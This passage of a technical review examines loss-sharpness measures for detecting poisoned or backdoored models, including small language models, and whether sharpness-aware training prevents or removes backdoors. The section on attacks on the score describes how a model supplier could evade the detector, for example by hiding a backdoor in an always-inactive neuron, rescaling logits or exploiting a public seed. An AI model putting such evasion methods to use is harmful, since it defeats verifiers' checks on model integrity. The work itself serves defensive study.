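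c = ‖average of gᵢ‖² / average of ‖gᵢ‖²

where gᵢ is the gradient on example i. This quantity, gradient coherence, lies between 0 and 1. For two examples whose gradients have equal length and meet at an angle θ, it is (1 + cos θ)/2. That gives 1 if the gradients point the same way, ½ if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its losses on two examples are ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². At w = 0 the gradients are −1 and 1, so they cancel. If both losses were ½w² instead, both gradients would be 0 there. The average loss has a gradient of 0 and a curvature of 1 in both cases, so neither number shows whether the examples disagree. The gradient on a batch of one example does, because its length is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree. The value of the average loss also differs, since it is 0.5 if they disagree and 0 if they agree.

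Low coherence is not a sign of corrupted data. Coherence is zero at any stationary point where the individual gradients are not all zero, and Chatterjee and Zielinski define it as zero where they are all zero. They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without poisoning and measured coherence on 50,000 examples. It rose from about 0.00002 to about 0.0008 in the first few passes through the data, then returned to about 0.00002 by the end of training.

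Ordinary image datasets also contain groups of examples whose gradients oppose each other. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, found many such groups when training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A step toward predicting "plane" whenever there is blue sky lowers the loss on planes and raises it on everything else photographed against the sky. Early in training, the network enters a narrow valley where these gradients balance. The gradients and curvatures on these images were much larger than on random ones, even though the data had not been poisoned.

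### What averaging does to memorized examples

The loss tends to curve sharply around individual memorized examples. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) measured how sharply the loss on each training image curves as the pixels change, and averaged the result over training. To test the measure, they gave 1% to 10% of the images wrong labels. A random mislabeled image scored higher than a random correctly labeled one at least 99.9% of the time on MNIST, 92.9% to 97.4% on CIFAR-10 and 84.3% to 90.9% on CIFAR-100 (this probability is called the AUROC).

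Someone who receives only the finished model can't average curvature over training. Garg and colleagues found that curvature on the CIFAR-100 training images rose until the network began to overfit, at around the twentieth pass through the data, and then fell as the network became more confident. The most memorized images had higher curvature than the rest throughout training, so the ranking of images by curvature may hold even when the overall level changes.

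*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) explains why memorization can look flat in the Hessian of a whole dataset. Each memorized example is sharp in its own direction in weight space, while behavior that many examples share uses the same directions for all of them. Suppose each of 1,000 examples has a curvature of 100 in a private direction and 1 in a shared one. Averaged over the examples, the curvature is 0.1 in each private direction and still 1 in the shared one. The largest eigenvalue, 1, gives no sign of the memorization, but the trace, 101, does.

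Merullo and colleagues edited models by removing the parts of certain weight matrices that lay in low-curvature directions. After the edit, a 7-billion-parameter language model recited 3.4% of a set of memorized training passages exactly, down from 99.9%. In an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, the edit reduced the share of mislabeled training images that received the memorized wrong label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised validation accuracy from 67.0% to 71.7%. But the language model also kept only 66% to 74% of its original performance on arithmetic, so low-curvature directions contain more than memorized data.

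An average can also be informative when single examples are not. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate images by removing noise, in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*. As these models began to copy their training images, the average input curvature on those images rose and diverged from the average on held-out images. But the curvature of a single image did not predict how often a model copied it.

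### Directional sharpness, step by step

Tan and colleagues designed a score, directional sharpness, to detect faults that disappear in a full-dataset average. With their default settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 16 random examples from the clean training set. Compute the loss Lₜ and the adaptive first-order sharpness sₜ on them.
2. Perturb the weights uphill along this batch's gradient, compute the gradient there, and use it to take a small downhill step from the unperturbed weights. This is one update of SAM, the sharpness-aware training method.
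3. Repeat from the new weights with a fresh batch until there are ten readings.
4. Compute the standard deviation of ln(sₜ²/Lₜ), with a small constant added inside the logarithm to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

A low score means the ratio sₜ²/Lₜ stays steady from one reading to the next. A score of 1.1 means one standard deviation is a factor of 3 in the ratio, and a score of 5.7 means it is a factor of about 300.

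The case for taking several steps draws on *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025), which analyzes how SGD and SAM behave near a minimum, treating the loss as quadratic. The theory predicts that minima where each example has its own sharp directions are less stable than minima where examples share them, especially under SAM. Repeated SAM steps should therefore push a memorizing model out of its minimum. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is a reason not to rely on this, because SAM settled on a flat solution that generalized badly when they trained a similar two-layer network with biases.

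Ten steps may also be too few for such an escape. The default step size is 0.0001, so if the gradients at the perturbed points have length 1, the weights move by at most 0.001 in total. All ten readings would then come from almost the same point, and their spread would mostly reflect differences between batches. The number of steps made little difference in Tan and colleagues' tests on honest models. Going from five steps to ten changed the score's rank correlation with the generalization gap from 0.702 to 0.708 for batches of 16, and from 0.712 to 0.691 for batches of 8. They do not report the score with the weights held fixed, which would be a direct check.

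### What the two theorems prove

A minimum is stable here if SAM keeps the expected loss near it within a constant multiple of its starting value. The stability theorem shows that the expected value of sₜ² also stays bounded near a stable minimum, so if that value grows exponentially, the minimum is not stable. The theorem does not cover test error or backdoors. It also does not bound the score itself, because a few batches with almost no sharpness can make the logarithms vary widely even when every reading is tiny.

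The detection theorem compares small batches of size B with the full dataset of size N. For plain first-order sharpness,

average of sₜ² − ρ²‖g‖² = ρ² · (N − B)/(B(N − 1)) · (1 − c) · average of ‖gᵢ‖²

where g is the full gradient. With N = 50,000, B = 16, ρ = 0.05, a full gradient of zero and an average squared gradient of 4 per example, a typical small-batch reading is 0.025, while the full-dataset reading is zero. Smaller batches make the difference larger.

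This formula holds for every model, poisoned or not. It shows that small batches reflect the gradients on individual examples, but not that poisoning makes those gradients larger. Tan and colleagues assume that faulty models have low coherence, partly because of Garg and colleagues' results. But those results concern curvature with respect to the input, and training without poisoning also ends with low coherence.

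The two theorems are also hard to apply to the same model. The stability theorem assumes the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which a zero gradient means the lowest possible loss, here zero. It also assumes that the variance of the per-example gradients is at most σ² times the loss. At an exactly stationary point, every per-example gradient would then have to be zero, leaving nothing for small batches to detect. At a nearly stationary point, the two assumptions give

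c ≥ 1 / (1 + σ²/2μ)

where μ is the constant in the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. For c to be as low as 0.00002, σ² would have to be about 100,000 times μ.

### Tests on honest and faulty models

There is strong evidence that directional sharpness tracks the generalization gap of honest models. Tan and colleagues trained 1,152 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying the architecture, optimizer, learning rate, weight decay, batch size and dropout. Kendall's τ with the gap was about 0.70 for directional sharpness and 0.58 for worst-case adaptive sharpness, which means they ordered about 85% and 79% of pairs correctly. Ψ, which averages over changes to one setting at a time, was 0.69 for directional sharpness and 0.55 for worst-case sharpness. Directional sharpness took 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to compute, while worst-case sharpness took 210 seconds.

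They then compared good and faulty models with nearly equal accuracy on the test data a checker would normally use. The table gives the good model's value divided by the faulty model's, so a lower ratio means better separation. "Static" is adaptive first-order sharpness on the full clean training set.

| Fault | Directional | Static |
|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong labels, VGG-16 | 0.177 | 0.991 |
| 1% wrong labels | 0.122 | 0.676 |
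| Colored square that reveals the label, VGG-16 | 0.084 | 0.963 |
| BadNets backdoor, 1% poisoned, VGG-16 | 0.061 | 0.587 |
| BadNets backdoor, 1% poisoned, ResNet-18 | 0.253 | 0.972 |
| Sharpness-aware backdoor, 1% poisoned, ResNet-18 | 0.016 | 0.217 |
| Backdoor, small language model | 0.053 | 0.630 |
| Memorized noise, small language model | 0.083 | 0.664 |

The language models were four-layer GPT-2-style networks. The backdoored model had learned 99.3% of the planted patterns, but its accuracy on clean data was 96.9%, close to the good model's 97.4%.

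Directional sharpness gave the clearer separation every time, but the measure it was compared with was close to the length of a gradient. The table therefore does not show that the trace or the largest eigenvalue would have missed these faults. Worst-case sharpness, which does respond to curvature, appears only in the tests on honest models.

Testing the models on the clean training set might also have exposed some faults more simply. A model that has memorized a wrong label for an image should have a high loss when that image is given its correct label. Tan and colleagues matched the models on test accuracy but do not report the models' loss or accuracy on the clean training set.

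### Two honest models

To test whether the score could reveal how a model was trained, Tan and colleagues honestly trained two VGG-16 models on CIFAR-10, one with SGD and one with SAM. The SGD model scored 5.711 and the SAM model 1.123, a ratio of 0.197. That separation is about as large as the one from 10% wrong labels and larger than the one from the ResNet-18 backdoor. In a separate test of how well models withstand rounding of their weights, another honest SAM and SGD pair had a ratio of 0.240.

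The score correctly indicated that the SGD model in the first pair generalized worse, with a gap between test and training loss of 0.273 compared with 0.205. But a developer who used the score to test for poisoning, and rejected every model that scored more than four times as high as its reference, would have rejected both unpoisoned SGD models and accepted the backdoored ResNet-18.

Uneven confidence could produce such differences. Under cross-entropy, when a model is very confident and correct on an example, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the loss. The ratio sₜ²/Lₜ then does too, so dividing by the loss does not remove its influence. Suppose every example has a margin of 2 in half the batches and 10 in the other half, and the margins are equally sensitive to the weights. The ratio is then about 2,500 times as large for the less confident batches, which gives a score of 3.9. If all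 the margins were equal, the score would be zero.

### Choosing a threshold

Tan and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold on models of known quality for the same task. The two honest pairs show that these models also need to be trained with the same optimizer as the suspect model. Other settings probably matter too. In the VGG-16 backdoor test, the faulty model scored about 16 times as high as the good one. If that good model had scored 5.711, the faulty one would have scored about 94, and the ratios sₜ²/Lₜ would have had to differ by more than 75 orders of magnitude between batches. If the team used the same formula throughout, the scores of honest VGG-16 models must therefore have varied widely between experiments.

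Each row of the table compares one good model with one faulty model, so it is unclear how much the ratios would vary with the random seed. They seem to vary widely between rows. The same attack with the same share of poison gave 0.061 for one architecture and 0.253 for another, and 1% of wrong labels gave a clearer separation than 10%. The score is also noisy, since a standard deviation computed from ten readings would have a typical error of about 24% even if the logarithms followed a normal distribution. A developer can reduce this error with little compute by repeating the measurement with new batches, but measuring the variation between training runs requires training more models.

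The score also requires a trusted dataset. All the comparisons of good and faulty models used the clean training set, which a developer who doesn't know their data is poisoned would not have. Tan and colleagues mainly consider a different case, where a supplier claims to have trained a model on a particular authenticated dataset. The supplier could use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the data, that it computed the score correctly. Tan and colleagues estimate that this would take 89 minutes for a VGG-11, compared with 118,671 hours to prove the whole training run. The proof would not show that the score reflects the model's quality.

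### Attacks on the score itself

None of the published tests used an attack designed to lower directional sharpness. The sharpness-aware backdoor in the table comes from *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023), which looks for poison that still works after the victim retrains the model with a different random seed or architecture. It controls the sharpness of the attacker's loss, so it does nothing to make the clean loss look stable. This backdoor was the easiest fault in the table to detect.

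A supplier who controls the finished weights can easily mislead the test, for example by hiding the backdoor in a neuron that stays off on every clean training example. The SAM steps never move that neuron's weights, so if the batches are the same, the test gives the same readings with or without the backdoor, no matter how many steps it takes.

Dividing the model's logits by a constant can also lower the score, and it changes no predicted class. In the example with margins of 2 and 10, dividing by 5 lowers the score from 3.9 to 0.5. The average loss rises from 0.06 to 0.32, so a verifier who also checked the loss could notice.

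The random seed that selects the batches is public in Tan and colleagues' scheme. A supplier who learns the seed before committing to the weights needs to control the readings on only 160 examples with the default settings, or 40 with the smaller settings used for the 89-minute estimate. A verifier can prevent this by choosing the seed after the supplier has committed.

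## Does sharpness-aware training avoid or remove poisoned minima?

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does not reliably prevent training from reaching poisoned minima, but fine-tuning a finished model with SAM on clean data has removed many known backdoors. Using SAM on poisoned data from the start made networks react more strongly to the attacker's trigger. Flatness helps a model keep whatever it has learned, including a backdoor, so a flat minimum is weak evidence that the training data were clean.

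### One step of SAM

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM instead tries to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of them. To find that point cheaply, it uses the first-order shortcut of moving along the gradient. One update goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill to w + ε, where ε = ρ·g/‖g‖, and compute the gradient there.
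3. Return to w and take an ordinary downhill step using the second gradient.

The exact gradient of SAM's objective has an extra term because ε depends on w. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, which introduced the method in 2020, drops this term to save computation. An initial experiment that kept it gave worse results. Even without the term, each update takes two gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary gradient descent.

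For the loss (100a² + b²)/2, the gradient is (100a, b), which equals (1, 1) at a = 0.01 and b = 1. Plain gradient descent would therefore move equally far along a and b. With ρ = 0.1, SAM first moves uphill by about 0.071 in each coordinate, where the gradient is about (8.07, 1.07), so its descent step goes about 7.5 times as far along a, the steep direction, as along b.

With a step size of 0.01, the plain step lands at a = 0 and lowers the loss from 0.505 to 0.490. SAM's step overshoots to a = −0.071 and raises the loss to 0.739. The gradient there points almost entirely along a, the sharpest direction, so the next perturbation does too. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) cites evidence of a similar alignment late in the training of neural networks. Overshooting gains nothing in this bowl because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a network the curvature varies, so overshooting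 can move the weights to a flatter minimum, as a large step size does.

SAM often improves accuracy on clean data. In the 2020 experiments, a WideResNet trained with SAM reached a test error of 1.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.2% for ordinary training. Ordinary training was allowed twice as many passes through the data.

### Why SAM helps with wrong labels

SAM's early results with wrong labels suggested that it might also resist poisoning. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training with randomly corrupted labels. The 2020 results roughly matched those of the best methods designed for noisy labels. Kwon and colleagues later compared SAM with SGD directly.

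| Share of labels corrupted | SAM, 2020 paper | SGD, Kwon and colleagues | SAM, Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.1% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| 40% | 93.4% | 87.7% | 90.6% |
| 60% | 90.5% | 82.5% | 86.6% |
| 80% | 77.9% | 68.4% | 69.9% |

The advantage over SGD in the last two columns is 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) found a much larger advantage of 17 points when 30% of the labels were wrong. They used 1-SAM, which perturbs the weights separately for each example, and trained without data augmentation.

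The flatness of the final minimum does not easily explain these results. Test accuracy peaked partway through training, long before the loss had settled, and then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels. The 17-point gain is the difference in peak accuracy. SAM also raised peak accuracy in logistic regression, where the loss is convex and has no bad basins to avoid.

In logistic regression, SAM changes how much each example influences training. Suppose two images belong to the same class but one is mislabeled, and the model favors the true class by a logit of 2 on both. Each image's influence is proportional to the probability the model gives to the opposite of its label, which is 0.12 for the correctly labeled image and 0.88 for the mislabeled one. If SAM's perturbation shifts each logit by 1 against its label, these values rise to 0.27 and 0.95. The correctly labeled image's influence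 more than doubles, while the mislabeled one's grows by only 8%. The model therefore keeps learning from correctly labeled examples for longer before it starts to fit the mislabeled ones.

This reweighting also occurs in deep networks, but Baek and colleagues found that it explains little of SAM's benefit there. The gradient on an example is the product of the error in the model's output and the Jacobian, which measures how the output changes with each weight. Baek's team applied SAM's perturbation to one factor at a time in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

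| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM on the output error only | 54.1% |
| SAM on the Jacobian only | 69.2% |
| Full SAM | 69.5% |
| SGD with a penalty on the last layer | 60.8% |

For a two-layer linear network, they show that the Jacobian part acts approximately like a penalty on the last layer's weights and inputs. This penalty keeps the outputs small, so correctly labeled examples keep some loss and continue to influence training, while the loss on any mislabeled example is bounded. Adding a similar penalty to SGD gave about half of SAM's benefit in the ResNet18, so the penalty explains only part of that benefit.

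Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2024), in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, add that SAM's effect differs between individual weights. In the example with two images, if both have the same value for some feature, they pull that feature's weight in opposite directions, and SAM reduces the net pull toward the wrong label from 0.76 to 0.68. In image classifiers trained with 50% label noise, SAM shrank 35% to 45% of the gradient's entries in this way. Those entries increasingly pointed in the same direction as the gradient on mislabeled images alone.

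Luong and colleagues then restored these entries to their SGD values and left the rest of SAM unchanged. By the end of training, the network had memorized nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% under full SAM. Its accuracy on the correctly labeled images was about the same.

These experiments support the claim that SAM slows the memorization of random errors. They do not show that SAM finds a basin unaffected by the wrong labels, since a network trained long enough can still memorize many of them.

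### Does SAM move to a different basin?

SAM seems to find a flatter point near the one SGD would have reached, rather than moving to a different basin. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with SGD and switched to SAM near the end. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, one to five passes of SAM gave almost the same test error as using SAM throughout, and reduced the largest eigenvalue about as much. Using SAM only early in training made little difference to the final network.

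Their theory, for squared loss and a simplified form of SAM, describes two phases after the switch. The weights first leave SGD's minimum exponentially fast, then settle at a flatter minimum in the same valley. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a two-weight network,

f(x) = tanh(v · tanh(u·x))

trained to output 0 at x = 1. Every point with v = 0 is a minimum, and its largest curvature is tanh²(u). SAM moves along this line toward smaller values of u. Going from u = 2 to u = 0.5 lowers the curvature from 0.93 to 0.21, yet the network outputs 0 for every input at both points. In this example, SAM finds a flatter minimum without changing the model's behavior at all.

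In real networks, the change did improve test accuracy, so the function must have changed too. But Kwok and colleagues found that tiny disturbances could send a network into a different basin mainly at the very start of training. If an attacker influences the run that early, a few passes of SAM at the end are unlikely to undo the effect. Zhou and colleagues' timing results also may not apply to training with wrong labels, because the network may have memorized many of those labels before the switch to SAM.

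### Training with SAM on a backdoored dataset

SAM can strengthen a backdoor when the training data contains poisoned examples. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, measured how much each neuron's activation changes when a trigger is added to a clean image. In ResNet18 networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, SAM increased this change for the neurons that already reacted most to the trigger and could reduce it for the others. The most reactive neurons also had larger weights than under ordinary training.

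Zhang and colleagues support this with a result for two-layer ReLU networks. Under certain conditions on a neuron's output weight, one SAM update on a poisoned example raises the neuron's response to that example more than one SGD update does. The result and the measurements concern activations inside the network, so they alone do not show that the trigger works more often.

SAM helps with random label errors, but it is not a dependable way to avoid a backdoor. This may be because random errors have little in common, while triggered examples share a pattern and a label. SAM delays the memorization of isolated errors, but there is no obvious reason it would prevent a model from learning a simple rule that fits hundreds of examples.

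The stronger reaction to the trigger makes poisoned images easier to find. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with SAM on the suspect data, rescaled its internal features and passed them to existing detection methods. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the share of poisoned images detected rose by an average of 34.4 percentage points across ten attacks and five detectors. For example, the Spectral Signature detector found 32.9% of images with the Blended trigger after ordinary training and 90.6% after SAM training alone. Rescaling the features raised this to 94.6%.

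The approach used 250 trusted images per class and raised one detector's false alarm rate on clean images in the BadNets data from 0.1% to 13.3%. When only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the detectors found fewer than 60% of the poisoned images on average, though the attacks worked only 31.8% of the time.

### Repairing a model with clean data

SAM has worked better for fine-tuning an already backdoored model on clean examples only. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), call this method FT-SAM. In their main experiments, they started with PreActResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, then fine-tuned them for 100 passes over 2,500 clean images, equal to 5% of the training set.

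The table shows the attack success rate for six of the ten attacks. SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and LF makes subtle low-frequency changes.

| Attack | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| WaNet | 98.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Trojan | 100.0% | 35.5% | 4.1% |
| Blended | 97.7% | 82.2% | 4.9% |
| SSBA | 97.1% | 90.0% | 2.8% |
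| LF | 99.1% | 93.9% | 3.8% |
| Average of all ten attacks | 95.7% | 38.8% | 2.5% |

Average clean accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.1% with FT-SAM and to 91.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. The rise came from two attacks that had lowered clean accuracy to about 84.5%. For the other eight attacks, FT-SAM reduced average clean accuracy by about half a point.

With 500 clean images for the repair, attack success averaged 2.2% after FT-SAM and 48.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, and FT-SAM's clean accuracy averaged 90.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, FT-SAM lowered attack success from 89.6% to 1.2% across eight attacks, but clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 52.2%.

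Zhu and colleagues explain the results by the size of the weights. In their backdoored networks, the neurons that reacted most to the trigger also tended to have the largest weights. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed those neurons, because the model already fit the clean images and the gradients were small. FT-SAM uses the adaptive perturbation from Kwon and colleagues,

ε = ρ · T²g / ‖Tg‖

where T is again the diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. For equal gradients, a weight ten times as large as another moves a hundred times as far. The gradients at the perturbed point were much larger than those in ordinary fine-tuning, especially for the neurons tied to the backdoor, and the weights of those neurons shrank the most.

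This explanation attributes the repair to moving particular weights far enough, not to reaching a flat minimum. It fits the observation in *BackdoorBench* that some repaired models were sharper than the backdoored ones. It also suggests that FT-SAM would fail if the backdoor's neuron stayed off on every clean image, because SAM alone never moves such a neuron's weights.

Other teams have tested SAM as a way to repair poisoned models, with mixed results. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) applied FT-SAM to models with several backdoors at once. In one test, attack success fell from 98.7% to 1.7%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 86.5% to 82.1%. Karim and colleagues' purification methods, which also aim for flatter minima, had similar success against common attacks.

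A low attack success rate right after a repair may not last if an attacker can interfere with the model again. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) measured how well repaired models withstood a further attack. It found that combining SAM with a defense that reconstructs the trigger was less robust than a method designed to move the repaired model farther from the backdoored one.

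There is good evidence that fine-tuning with SAM on clean data removes many standard backdoors from image classifiers. The evidence does not cover every backdoor, and the method requires data that the developer can trust to be clean.

### Flat regions preserve what a model has learned

When fine-tuning moves a model away from a minimum of an earlier loss, that loss rises less if the minimum is flatter, so the model retains more of what it learned earlier.

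*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) added a short period of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to the training of OLMo2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, before its final training stages. The model then forgot less during supervised fine-tuning and when the researchers stored its weights at 4-bit precision. SAM did not always improve the model's loss before fine-tuning, so its main advantage appeared only after later changes to the weights.

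Flatness can also protect a backdoor. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) reports that backdoors in flat regions can better survive later fine-tuning. The defenses it tested included SAM fine-tuning. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary backdoors in language models often lie in sharp, narrow basins and fade during fine-tuning, while backdoors in broader basins tend to persist.

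These findings limit what FT-SAM's success shows, because Zhu and colleagues repaired models whose attackers had not tried to make the backdoors last. A developer who trains with SAM on unfiltered data also flattens the full training loss, which includes the attacker's examples. This might make a backdoor in those data harder to remove later.

### Is a flat result evidence of clean data?

Flatness is evidence of clean data only if clean training produces flat minima more often than poisoned training does. Suppose 95% of clean models and 90% of poisoned models pass a flatness test after SAM training, and a developer initially gives a model a 10% chance of being poisoned. If the model passes, that chance falls only to 9.5%. Nobody has established these pass rates for SAM-trained models, but SAM tends to flatten whatever loss it trains on, which is a reason to expect the two rates to be close.

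SAM can also lower sharpness without making the model's function simpler. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, divided SAM's push toward lower sharpness into a part that works through the logits and a part that works through the Jacobian. In vision transformers, the two parts were similar in size for most of training. In language models trained on web text, the logit part dominated, and the two parts tended to oppose each other.

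SAM can lower sharpness through the logits just by making the model more confident. A model that confidently gives an attacker's chosen answer could therefore look flat even on triggered inputs. SAM may raise confidence in some settings and lower it in others, since Baek and colleagues found that in image classifiers trained with noisy labels, it reduced the size of the last layer's weights and inputs, which tends to lower confidence.

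The imbalance may explain why SAM does poorly in pretraining language models. Singh and colleagues found that models trained with SAM usually had higher loss on held-out text than models trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer, even though SAM used about twice as much computation per step. Their alternative, Functional-SAM, perturbs only the Jacobian. It performed better than AdamW and SAM over the same number of steps, including in models with more than a billion parameters.

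SAM may still be useful after pretraining. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) uses it while training language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and reports that it reduces how much this training narrows the range of their responses. This benefits ordinary performance but does not show that the resulting models are free of poison.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, SAM led two-layer networks with biases to flat solutions that failed on new inputs, even without an attack. Because the optimizer affects sharpness, a developer who measures the sharpness of a suspect model trained with SAM needs clean reference models trained with SAM at the same ρ.
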